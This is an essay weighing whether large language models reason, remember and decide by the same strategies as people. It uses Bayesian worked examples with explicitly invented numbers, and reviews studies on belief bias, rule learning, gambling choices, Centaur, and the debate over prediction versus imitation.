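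The fourth premise needs similar support. If two people make the same odd mistake, we can reasonably guess that they did the task the same way, because people have similar brains and we have often been able to check such guesses. We have much less experience checking them when comparing people with LLMs. The "other things" in "other things equal" include this background knowledge, so the premise can't be applied to LLMs just because it works for people.

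Even the idea that models with fewer adjustable numbers predict better has exceptions. Dubova and colleagues show curves fitted to noisy data from a cubic equation. A straight line is too simple to capture the pattern, and a polynomial of degree twenty follows the noise and predicts badly, but a polynomial of degree one thousand predicts well again. This is probably because the fitting procedure picks a well-behaved curve from the many that would fit, so counting the adjustable numbers is a poor guide to how simple the fitted curve is.

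Simple models can also mislead researchers. In a computer simulation that Dubova and colleagues describe, artificial scientists learned about a world while holding mistaken models of it. Those who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who chose experiments to confirm, refute or compare their existing ones. A psychologist who assumes that LLMs share our strategies, and tests them only on effects known from people, might similarly miss strategies that people don't use. Climate scientists often combine forecasts from many models instead of choosing one. For LLMs, the equivalent would be to consider both hypotheses and give each a probability.

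### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that the prior probability of a shared strategy on some task is 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for different strategies. The model then makes an odd human error, which has a probability of 0.6 if the strategies are shared and 0.1 if they are not. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of sharing:

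(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

In a thousand such tasks, the model and people would share a strategy on 200, and the model would make the human error on 120 of those. It would also make that error on 80 of the other 800 tasks. That gives 200 tasks with a matching error, of which 120, or 60%, involve a shared strategy.

Now suppose that the model gives the correct answer, as people do, and that this has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the strategies are shared. The probability of sharing is then 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.76), so it stays at 0.2. Correct answers would be evidence of sharing only if the human strategy made them more probable than other strategies do. If the model *fails* to make the human error, the probability of sharing falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 0.1.

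The result depends on both the prior and the rival hypothesis. If the error is common in training text, its probability without a shared strategy might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the posterior would be only about 0.23. If the prior were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the original evidence would raise it more than fivefold, to about 0.11, but a shared strategy would still be improbable. Sober draws this distinction between relative and absolute plausibility when he discusses chimpanzees, which comfort their young as people do. This similarity may make it more plausible that chimpanzees feel empathy when they do so, without making it highly probable.

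### Why ten effects may not count ten times

A supporter of the similarity view may reply that many effects match, not just one. If ten effects were independent under each hypothesis, and each favoured sharing by a factor of six, the combined factor would be 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. With the same prior of 0.2, the odds in favour of sharing would be about 15 million to one.

But the effects in such lists are often related. Besides the advantage of a list's first and last words, Sripada reports that in LLMs, as in people, recalling one word tends to prompt recall of its neighbours, especially the word that came after it. These are different measurements of how a system retrieves items from a sequence. A single feature of a model's attention might produce several of these effects, whether or not it resembled anything in human memory.

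In the extreme case, one feature produces all ten effects or none. If that feature has a probability of 0.6 with a shared strategy and 0.1 without one, then so does the full set of ten effects, and the posterior is 0.6, the same as after one effect. In a less extreme case, the first effect makes the others very likely on either hypothesis. If each of the remaining nine then has a probability of 0.9 with a shared strategy and 0.8 without one, together they multiply the odds by only about 2.9, and the posterior rises from 0.6 to about 0.81.

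The effects would count for more only if they came from different parts of cognition and researchers had some reason to think that no single non-human feature, and no single body of text, accounts for them all. Researchers would also have to report the effects that failed to appear. With the original numbers, and assuming independence, three matches and seven failures would leave the probability of sharing at about 0.16, slightly lower than before any tests. Reporting only the three matches would make it look like 0.98.

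## Whether models reason, remember and decide as people do

The first premise of the Occam's razor argument is that LLMs match people in what they get right and in their incidental errors. Most published comparisons of reasoning, memory and choice use models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the exact scores matter less than where models match people and where they don't.

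### Logic and hidden rules

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion "belief bias". For example, "All birds lay eggs, and robins lay eggs, so robins are birds" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. The flaw is much easier to see if we replace the robins with crocodiles. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) cites several direct comparisons of people and LLMs on logic problems, which found similar patterns of success and failure, including effects of content like this one.

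Loo and colleagues are cautious about what the similarity means. People may have a sound grasp of logic that their beliefs interfere with, or they may never separate the form of an argument from its content. Psychologists still disagree about which is true. Either explanation could apply to LLMs too, so a person and a model could show the same bias for different reasons. A model could also pick up belief bias from text. Its training data presumably describes robins as birds far more often than it describes crocodiles as birds, which might be enough to make the model accept one argument and reject the other.

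Loo and colleagues tested LLMs on a task that is unlikely to resemble anything in the training text. It came from a 2016 study in which Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to learn an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, picked out the ones they thought were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". For the LLMs, Loo and colleagues replaced the pictures with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle". They then compared how quickly people and models learned each rule and what mistakes they made while learning it.

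The best existing account of how people infer rules from examples was a family of Bayesian programs. These build candidate rules from logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", then score each rule against the examples. Over four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that LLMs fit human behaviour at least as well, although nobody had built those operators into them. The LLMs also made different predictions from the Bayesian programs about which rules a learner infers, so they were probably not running the same procedure.

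The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* reported what appears to be the same study in January 2026. Roman Feiman told the newspaper that the work had changed his mind about an old claim that neural networks could not reason logically. David Badre, who chairs Feiman's department but took no part in the study, thought it suggested that LLMs rely on "similar underlying computations". This goes further than the results allow, because the Bayesian programs also fit people well. If those programs work differently from the LLMs, at least one of the two must fit people well without working as they do.

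Jake Russin, another Brown researcher who was not involved, pointed out that human-like behaviour might come from imitation. Imitation is a less likely explanation here than for belief bias, because the adjectives were invented. So rule learning is one of the better pieces of evidence for the similarity view, though it doesn't show what procedure the models used.

### Lists, letters and a car wash

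Sripada's main example about memory was that LLMs, like people, do better with the first and last items of a list than with the middle. The textbook explanation for people is that they have had more time to rehearse the first items, and the last few are still in short-term memory when they begin to recall. If people have to count backwards for half a minute before recalling the list, they largely lose the advantage for the last items but keep it for the first.

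An LLM does not rehearse a list between words, and the words in its prompt do not fade, since attention can reach any of them. If it recalls the middle of the list less well, the cause is probably something else, such as what it learned in training about where important material tends to appear in a document. Researchers could test this by putting irrelevant text between the list and the request to recall it, or by putting more filler between the words. If the model's recall curve then changed as the human curve does, that would be much stronger evidence of a resemblance than a dip in the middle.

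Letter counting is usually cited as evidence that models do not think like people. Sripada's reply about tokens works well for "strawberry", but it does not explain why GPT-4 had trouble counting 29 letters when it could count 30. Software splits lists of 29 and 30 letters into tokens in much the same way, and a person who counts one letter at a time has no special difficulty with 29. The error therefore suggests that GPT-4 was not counting one letter at a time. A reasoning model can write out a word letter by letter in its chain of thought and number the letters as it goes, as a careful child might. So the same network may count as people do when it can write out its steps, but in some other way when it has to answer at once.

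A model that recommends walking rather than driving to a car wash 500 feet away has likely answered a familiar question about how to make a short trip instead of the one it was asked. The error has nothing to do with tokens. People make this kind of mistake too, as the Moses illusion shows, and Sripada nearly made it with the car wash. But one near miss doesn't show how often people get the question wrong. To compare people with models, a researcher would have to ask a few hundred people who did not suspect a trick, and test models both with and without time to reason.

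### Thinking time and tokens

Reasoning models allow a rough comparison of effort between people and models. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study that Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in PNAS in November 2025. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed each person in milliseconds, but counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

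The models wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within each type of problem and between types. Arithmetic took the least time and writing, and the ARC challenge took the most. In the ARC challenge, the solver looks at pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid in each pair becomes the other, and applies the same change to a new grid. Fedorenko found the similarity between people and models striking because the models' developers had not been aiming for it.

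Almost any step-by-step method needs more steps for a harder problem. Adding two six-digit numbers takes longer than adding two single-digit ones, whether we use a pencil or an abacus. We would therefore probably see this match whether or not models and people share a strategy, so it is only slight evidence that they do. The ARC result could also come from copying. A ten-by-ten grid has a hundred cells, and a model that copies it into its chain of thought may use a hundred tokens or more before it has solved anything.

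A better test would use problems that are hard for one method but easy for another, just as longer lists would help distinguish Ann's method from Ben's. If people slowed down as Ann does on some family of problems, and the models' token counts rose at the same rate, that would be better evidence about the method than a general agreement that ARC is harder than arithmetic.

De Varda also pointed out that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He suspects that the real computation happens in the network's internal states and not in the words, much as people can think without language. If so, we can use the number of tokens to estimate how much work a model did, but not to identify which steps it took.

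### Gambles and hidden odds

People and models differ more clearly in how they choose between gambles. Suppose someone offers you either $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is $6 (50% of $12), but many people would still take the $5.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned in a chain of thought, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers told GPT-4o to take the participant's place and choose for itself, it was almost as rational, with a correlation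 of 0.90. When they asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people do.

Without a chain of thought, the models' choices were less rational but not much more like people's. The correlation between GPT-4o's choices and expected value fell to 0.28. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers of a related model, GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that it sometimes ignored the probabilities and treated every outcome as equally likely.

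Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, in which someone sees what another person chose and has to work out what that person likes. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97. Psychologists had already found that people tend to interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own are not very rational. GPT-4o therefore resembled people when it judged someone else's choice but not when it made one. The second experiment alone would have made it seem that GPT-4o thinks about decisions as people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may partly explain the difference, since editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of what people publish.

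A more recent experiment separates gathering evidence from using it. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues describe a game with four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked at any time, and then says which button is biased. Forty-six people completed a hundred games each, and a wide range of LLMs played more than 55,000 games in text.

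There is an exact rule for using the evidence. Each red result from a button multiplies the odds that it, rather than a given untested button, is the biased one by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Each green result multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. If one button gives three reds in a row and the others are untested, the probability that it is the biased one rises from 25% to 66%. A green result on the next press lowers it to 28%.

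To describe how players depart from this rule, Guiomar and colleagues fitted the same small model to people and LLMs. Its memory for the evidence follows this equation:

memory now = (1 − β) × memory before + new evidence

If β is zero, the player gives all the evidence its proper weight. A player with a positive β forgets, so recent results count for more. A player with a negative β is stubborn and gives early results too much weight. Other parameters measure how closely choices follow the remembered evidence, whether the player favours certain buttons regardless of the evidence, and how well the player avoids blocked buttons.

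People found the biased button in about 61% of games, as did the best LLM, GPT-5 mini. Guessing would have found it in 25%. More reasoning moved the LLMs' β closer to zero and made their final answers follow the evidence more closely. The strongest reasoning models judged the evidence at least as well as people did. However, reasoning helped much less with choosing which button to press next. In those choices, all the LLMs responded less to the evidence than people did, and the best quarter of the human players clearly outperformed them.

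There is one best way to add up the evidence, so any two good players will end up with similar values of β, whether they calculate odds or just keep a rough tally of reds and greens. The agreement between people and LLMs on β may therefore reflect competence more than a common strategy. They differed in how they chose buttons, which has no such simple formula because the player does not know when the game will end or which buttons will be blocked. The comparison isn't perfect, since people played with a graphical display and the models with text, but the difference is harder to explain away than the agreement.

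### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let participants choose their own goals, whereas most experiments assign one. In a game about alchemy, the player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by selecting two or four ingredients in the right order. The game shows whether the recipe worked. Knowing some recipes helps with others, but the player isn't told this. After 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes the player could work out from the rest. Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur.

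People spread their efforts widely. They brewed the potion they were aiming for on 40% of attempts, many times the rate expected from guessing, and scored 64% on the test of familiar potions. Once they had learned several recipes, they often cycled through them, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while free to choose, but their scores dropped sharply on the test because they had tended to repeat one recipe that worked. Claude did poorly throughout, though it improved a good deal when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

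People and models also searched for recipes differently. Many people tried ingredients in the order they appeared on screen, starting with first and second, then first and third. This saves effort, since the player needs to remember only the last attempt. No model did this, even when Molinaro and colleagues cut its access to earlier rounds to something like human memory. The difference is therefore hard to excuse, as Sripada excuses "strawberry", on the grounds that a model normally has the whole history of the game in its prompt and so has less need of the trick.

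Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as people did, and it went through the potions in cycles. It was also nearly perfect on the test of familiar recipes. But when Molinaro and colleagues compared all their measurements, each of the five models, including Gemini, was further from its nearest human than people were from their nearest fellow participant.

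This conclusion changed little when models used chain of thought or were told to act like a student participant, or when GPT-5.4 played on the same screen as the people had. But some of the gap may come from motivation rather than methods of learning. People get bored, and many seem to enjoy finding out how something works even when they aren't paid to. A model trained with rewards for correct answers might keep brewing the same potion for that reason alone, however it found the recipe.

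### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to turn an LLM into a model of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote the records of about 60,000 participants as plain text. They kept Llama's weights fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict each participant's next response. They ignored errors on the rest of the text during training so that Centaur would learn to predict the responses and not the instructions.

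Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured fit by the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each person's choice, so lower is better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
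| A familiar experiment with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after training on other numbers of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, against 57% for the psychologists' models. It outperformed those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. Centaur also behaved like people when it played some of the games itself. In one, players guess another player's moves. Like people, Centaur did much better when the other player was human (64% correct) than when it was an artificial agent (35%).

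Centaur is impressive as a tool for prediction, but researchers dispute whether it shows anything about strategy. Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using shortcuts on the four tasks it predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur kept predicting what people had chosen, and again beat those models on every task. With everything deleted except the record of earlier choices, such as a string of J's and I's, it still beat those models on two of the four.

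The last of these results is the most damaging, because a bare string of letters contains no information about trees, points or gardens. Centaur must have been using regularities in the responses themselves, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to switch. These regularities explain only part of its success, since it predicted better with the full original text. The earlier results are easier to explain. Without the instructions, the text still described each trial and its reward, from which a reader might guess the task. And there is no reason to expect a system that has learned only to predict people to follow an instruction to say "J". Liu and Ding do not conclude that the general approach is hopeless.

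Da Pelo and colleagues tried to reproduce Centaur's fit to human decisions without its training. They used a game in which the player picks a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and then chooses an alien who may have treasure. Each ship usually goes to one planet but sometimes to the other. The researchers described the reward structure to five ordinary LLMs and compared them with 300 human decisions. The LLMs scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, where lower is better. Four of the five were significantly worse than Centaur by an approximate test.

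A bigger problem with this comparison is that the LLMs may have had the unfair advantage of seeing the current trial's reward, which human players learn only after they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69. Random guessing would give 0.69. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary LLMs can predict people as well as Centaur does from the same information.

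Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur on how closely its structure resembles what psychologists believe people do in this game. It met only one of four requirements, keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. They gave it no credit for learning from feedback, because its weights do not change during the game, or for planning, because it has no explicit table of which ship goes where. Both judgments could be wrong, because a model can learn in context by holding what it has learned in its activations, and a network might represent the routes internally without an explicit table. Checking for such a representation requires examining the network, but Da Pelo and colleagues inferred the answer from its design, which comes close to the Re-description Fallacy.

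The objection about response times is stronger. Binz and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when Centaur's predictions were more evenly spread over the options. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this spread is calculated from the predicted choices, and people are known to be slower when they are less certain. A system that predicts choices well will therefore also get response times roughly right, so the times are not separate evidence of a match with people.

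Tasks outside Centaur's training are a better test of whether it learned human strategies or only human answers. If it had learned the strategies, it should have carried them into the alchemy game, but it brewed potions worse than people did and avoided repeating a potion more than they did. Guiomar and colleagues likewise found that ordinary reasoning models resembled people in the button game more closely than LLMs with Centaur's kind of training did. Centaur did generalise to several new experiments in Binz and colleagues' own tests, so its skill isn't confined to memorised tasks. But predicting someone's next choice from a record of their earlier ones is easier than behaving like them from the start.

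### Whether better models make more human errors

If LLMs were converging on human strategies, we might expect their mistakes to become more like ours as they improve. The gambling experiment allows a rough check, because Liu and colleagues tested models of different abilities. These are the correlations when the models predicted people's choices with a chain of thought:

| Model | With the option of higher expected value | With people's actual choices |
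|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The larger Llama was more rational than the smaller one and predicted human choices better. The models after it were more rational still, but hardly any better at predicting human choices. They made fewer errors of the kinds people make, as well as fewer of other kinds.

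Other experiments fit this pattern. In the Stroop-like task, larger models came closer to human accuracy. In the button game, where most LLMs started out worse than people, more reasoning made them judge evidence more as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro already resembled people in the alchemy game, but when it reasoned at length, it repeated potions less often than people did and went through them in more cycles.

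*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports a similar effect for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as preselecting an option. With more reasoning, the strongest models became about as hard to influence as people, who are still somewhat susceptible. But GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much with medium effort.

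So it seems that weak models make many mistakes that people don't, better ones make mistakes more like ours, and the best may avoid our mistakes too. If so, a model's errors will look most human when it is about as good at a task as we are. This is close to Max H's point that two systems of equal skill may make similar errors whatever produces them. A match found in one year's models may also disappear in the next year's, even if the underlying strategy is no less human, because a person who calculates carefully avoids these errors too.

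## Rival explanations: simple association and imitation of human text

The second premise of the Occam's razor argument was that if LLMs use different strategies from people, we need to posit a second kind of mechanism and explain why its output should match ours. Two rival explanations are meant to do both with few extra assumptions. One is that LLMs rely only on simple associations between words. The other is that they make human mistakes because they imitate human text, which is full of them.

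### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, though a passer-by might have thought it understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could produce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this rule, known as Morgan's canon, as widely used in psychology.

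Morgan's canon can make parsimony count against the view that LLMs think like people. Suppose an LLM is asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and it falls for the Moses illusion by answering "two". It may have recalled the story and failed to check the name, much as a person might. Or the words "animals", "kind" and "Ark" may make "two" a likely continuation, whoever the question names. The canon favours the second explanation because association is the lower process.

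However, a lower process can also be a human one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that nearly all vertebrates learn by association, as do honeybees and cuttlefish. People do too, and a person may answer "two" because Moses and the Ark both come from the Bible and nothing seems out of place. In that case, people and LLMs would share the strategy of association. The canon is a reason not to credit LLMs with anything sophisticated, but it isn't a reason to think that they work differently from people.

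Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He noticed that explanations often look simple only because they appeal to familiar human traits. "The dog knows how the latch works" is a short explanation, but it credits the dog with understanding a mechanism. "The LLM misread the question" may seem simple for the same reason.

According to Clatterbuck and Sober, Morgan justified the canon by assuming that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough for a task, the higher one adds nothing. Training resembles evolution in this respect, because it strengthens whatever reduces the network's errors. If a network can already predict the right word by association with the neighbouring words, it gains little on that question from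 a more elaborate process. But it may have developed such a process for questions where association fails, and may also use it where association would be enough.

### Whether lower means simpler

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober objects that the canon ranks kinds of process, whereas simplicity in statistics depends on how many adjustable numbers a model has. He discusses experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for food that a barrier hides from its rival, but shows no such preference if the barrier is transparent. It also prefers food that the experimenters hid while its rival was absent.

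The higher explanation is that the chimpanzee forms beliefs about what its rival has seen. Sober's model of this has two adjustable numbers, which are the probabilities that it takes the food if it thinks its rival saw it and if it thinks its rival did not. The lower explanation relies only on beliefs about physical facts. It needs a separate pair of probabilities for opaque barriers, for transparent barriers and for the rival's presence when the food was hidden, which makes six. Sober compares the models using the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

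score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable numbers

The lower explanation therefore starts four points behind. It gets the better score only if its best-fitting version makes the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the best-fitting version of the higher explanation does. Whether it does depends on the data, but the example shows that the higher explanation can be the simpler one.

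If an LLM makes human-like errors on twenty tasks, explaining each with its own association may produce a longer and less predictive account than a single general process would. A set of separate associations is therefore not necessarily the simpler explanation. This argument favours a general process, but that process could still be one that no human brain uses.

Sober also considers reading the canon as a claim about what is probable before any evidence comes in. He compares it to the assumption that a basket is more likely to contain no apples than one, and more likely to contain one than two. We might believe this after looking into many baskets, but logic alone doesn't support it. Similarly, we would need to know how often trained networks use only association before assuming that an LLM does.

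### The error of denying too much

Some psychologists prefer the canon because it seems cautious, since they think wrongly crediting an animal with a human trait is worse than wrongly denying it one. Andrews and Huss (2014) call the second mistake anthropectomy, from the Greek for "human" and "cut out". In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, they argue that the usual methods of psychology give no reason to prefer it to the first.

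Those methods start from a null hypothesis, a default that the experiment may reject. In animal research, the default is usually that the animal lacks the trait. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss make much the same distinction as Sober between the razors of silence and denial. An experiment that finds no evidence of the trait leaves the question open, but sceptics about animal minds often conclude that the animal lacks it. That conclusion is a factual claim that may be false, and caution does not justify it.

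Researchers can make the same mistake with LLMs. If a small study fails to find a human-like pattern in a model's errors, they can reasonably withhold judgement. To conclude that the model works differently from people, they would also need to know that the study would probably have found the pattern if it were there.

The primatologist Frans de Waal went further and made similarity the default assumption, at least for people and their close relatives. He argued by counting evolutionary changes. If people and chimpanzees share a trait, one change in a common ancestor can explain both cases, while separate origins require two. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts the count but doubts de Waal's claim that it makes similarity more probable than difference. Sober grants only that a trait's presence in people raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too.

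LLMs and people have no common ancestor, so de Waal's argument doesn't apply to them. LLMs do inherit something from people through text, but text often leaves out how people arrived at what they wrote.

### "Just" predicting words

Critics who hold the association view often say that LLMs "just" predict the next word. Hussain and colleagues use the mocking label "Justaism" for claims like this, which dismiss LLM cognition without specifying what the models lack. They use evolution to argue that a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. They add that several well-known theories of the brain also give prediction a central role. If being a predictor ruled out cognition, people might not have it either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at any level of description where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next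 piece of sensory data.

Hussain and colleagues also mention the claim that LLMs only reproduce memorised patterns. They complain that critics rarely show how much of an answer comes from memory, or why relying on memory, as people also do, should be evidence against cognition.

These replies seem right, but they don't show that LLMs are like us. Hussain and colleagues are careful to limit their case to cognition in general, which might include animals and machines that think quite differently from people. The replies rebut a bad argument for the different-strategy hypothesis but give little support to the shared-strategy hypothesis.

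### Predictors and imitators

The second rival explanation, the imitation hypothesis, is harder to answer. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023; "GPTs" are LLMs like OpenAI's), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how a system could reproduce human errors without being prone to them. He asks us to imagine an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. She will make those mistakes when she plays that person on stage, but this doesn't mean she is as error-prone as they are.

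Suppose a teacher knows that Ann always loses one ten somewhere in a long addition, such as her sum from 1 to 100. The teacher could predict her answer by using Ben's formula to get 5,050 and subtracting ten. Both would write 5,040, but the teacher would not have added the numbers one by one or made a slip. Yudkowsky would call the teacher a predictor rather than an imitator. The imitation hypothesis also covers such a predictor, because its errors match ours only because of what it has learned about us.

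Yudkowsky also argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply the primes 101 and 103 and write down the product, 10,403, followed by the two primes. A model that reads "10,403" and has to predict the primes must factor it, which is much more work than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, a person may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a different task from being human, and a harder one, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as we do.

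One reader objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the network is trained to predict, not what it does once trained. The reader also noted that to argue for different thinking, Yudkowsky needed to show that the task is different, not that it is harder. Both objections seem fair. Predicting a text sometimes requires a different procedure from writing it, as the list of primes shows, but much ordinary text may be easiest to predict by doing roughly what the writer did.

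The actress may need to do this too. She can memorize your usual mistakes, but to guess what you will get wrong on an unfamiliar problem, she may have to work through it as you would. Hussain and colleagues similarly argue that people had goals when they wrote, so a network that models those goals may predict the text better. Learning to predict text well could therefore lead a network to acquire some human strategies, even if the network as a whole is nothing like a person.

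### Alien text and program logs

In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, Max H develops the idea that predictors need not resemble what they predict. He imagines aliens training a transformer on their own internet, and asks whether it would think like the aliens or like our LLMs. If it worked much like our LLMs internally but made the kinds of mistakes the aliens make, that would suggest the mistakes come from the training text rather than from how the model works. He also allows that aliens, people and both kinds of LLM may think alike in some important sense, in which case the example would not distinguish between them.

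In another of Max H's examples, a model learns only from logs and other text that computer programs produce. To predict the next line of a log, it could work out what program wrote the log and run that program internally, or it could memorise many logs and fill in something similar. He expects it would do something closer to the second. Even a programmer who runs a short Python program in their head doesn't first translate it into machine instructions, as a computer does. The programmer still predicts the computer's output correctly, and an LLM might likewise predict what people write without thinking the way they do.

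Like the tide tables, this example shows only that such predictors are possible, not that LLMs trained on human text are among them.

A commenter replied that Max H had compared LLMs with the wrong kind of human thinking. Someone asked for exact next-token probabilities will stop and build an explicit model of the problem, so the commenter suggested asking many experienced programmers for a snap judgement instead. The commenter thought that GPT-4 played chess more like a grandmaster who is blindfolded, slightly drunk and short of time than like a beginner doing their best.

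The commenter also distinguished this view, that LLMs do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, from imitation. If the view is right, a model that learned from sensor readings would still make careless mistakes, whereas it would not if LLMs make them only because people's careless mistakes are in their training text. The commenter added that the view would be false if a later LLM could debug an unfamiliar, complex system without tools by building a detailed model of how it works. The view is narrower than the claim that LLMs think like people, since it leaves out deliberate reasoning, but it is much easier to test.

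Max H was not convinced, and asked whether a newer model that stopped making such mistakes would have a fundamentally different kind of cognition from its predecessor. He thought it more likely that both models used non-human processes, and that the newer one used them more skilfully.

### A calculation with three hypotheses

The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, grouped all strategies that differ from people's into one hypothesis, and a single odd human error raised the probability of a shared strategy from 0.2 to 0.6. Now suppose we separate out imitation and give it a prior of 0.2, the same as a shared strategy, which leaves 0.6 for the other strategies. An error that is common in text can be equally likely under imitation and a shared strategy.

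| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the error | Prior × probability | After the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Imitation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Other differences | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.30, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The error still doubles the probability that the model shares the human strategy, but it raises the probability of imitation just as much. The model is now more likely than not to be using a different strategy.

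More evidence of the same kind would leave sharing and imitation equally probable. A second, independent error with the same probabilities would raise each to 0.48 and reduce other differences to 0.04. However many such errors we collected, sharing could never exceed 0.5. A long list of matching errors can therefore rule out most non-human strategies, but it can't help us decide between sharing and imitation.

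A second human error, one that the training text gives the model no reason to make, would distinguish sharing from imitation. Under either imitation or other differences, the model would make this error with a probability of 0.1. If it makes this error as well as the first, the probability of sharing rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If it doesn't, sharing falls to about 0.23 and imitation rises to 0.51.

But imitation might extend beyond the exact errors in the text. A model could learn from thousands of careless answers that people tend to overlook a wrong name, and apply this to questions nobody has asked before. If imitation gave the new error a probability of 0.4, seeing the error would raise the probability of sharing only to 0.57. People who disagree about LLMs often disagree about the 0.4 figure, since some think imitation is little more than copying and others think it is much more flexible.

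The second premise therefore fails for errors that are common in text, but is more plausible for errors we would not expect from imitation.

### Tests that could separate imitation from sharing

The most obvious test is to give a model a new task, but it is difficult to ensure that its training data contained nothing similar, a problem researchers call contamination. Roman Feiman, whose team taught LLMs invented adjectives such as "wudsy", made this point to The Brown Daily Herald. Invented words help, but the logic puzzles and guessing games that use them may still resemble ones in the training data.

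Researchers can check for imitation by comparing a well-known question with new ones of the same form. The Moses question appears in many articles about the Moses illusion, so a researcher might also ask "Which ocean did Magellan cross in 1492?" and see how often people and models answer "the Atlantic" without noticing that the voyage was Columbus's. If a model makes the human error only on the famous question, it probably learned that particular answer from text. But those articles also explain the trick, so a model may avoid the error on the famous question and still make it on the new ones. A researcher who tested only the famous question would then underestimate how similar the model is to people.

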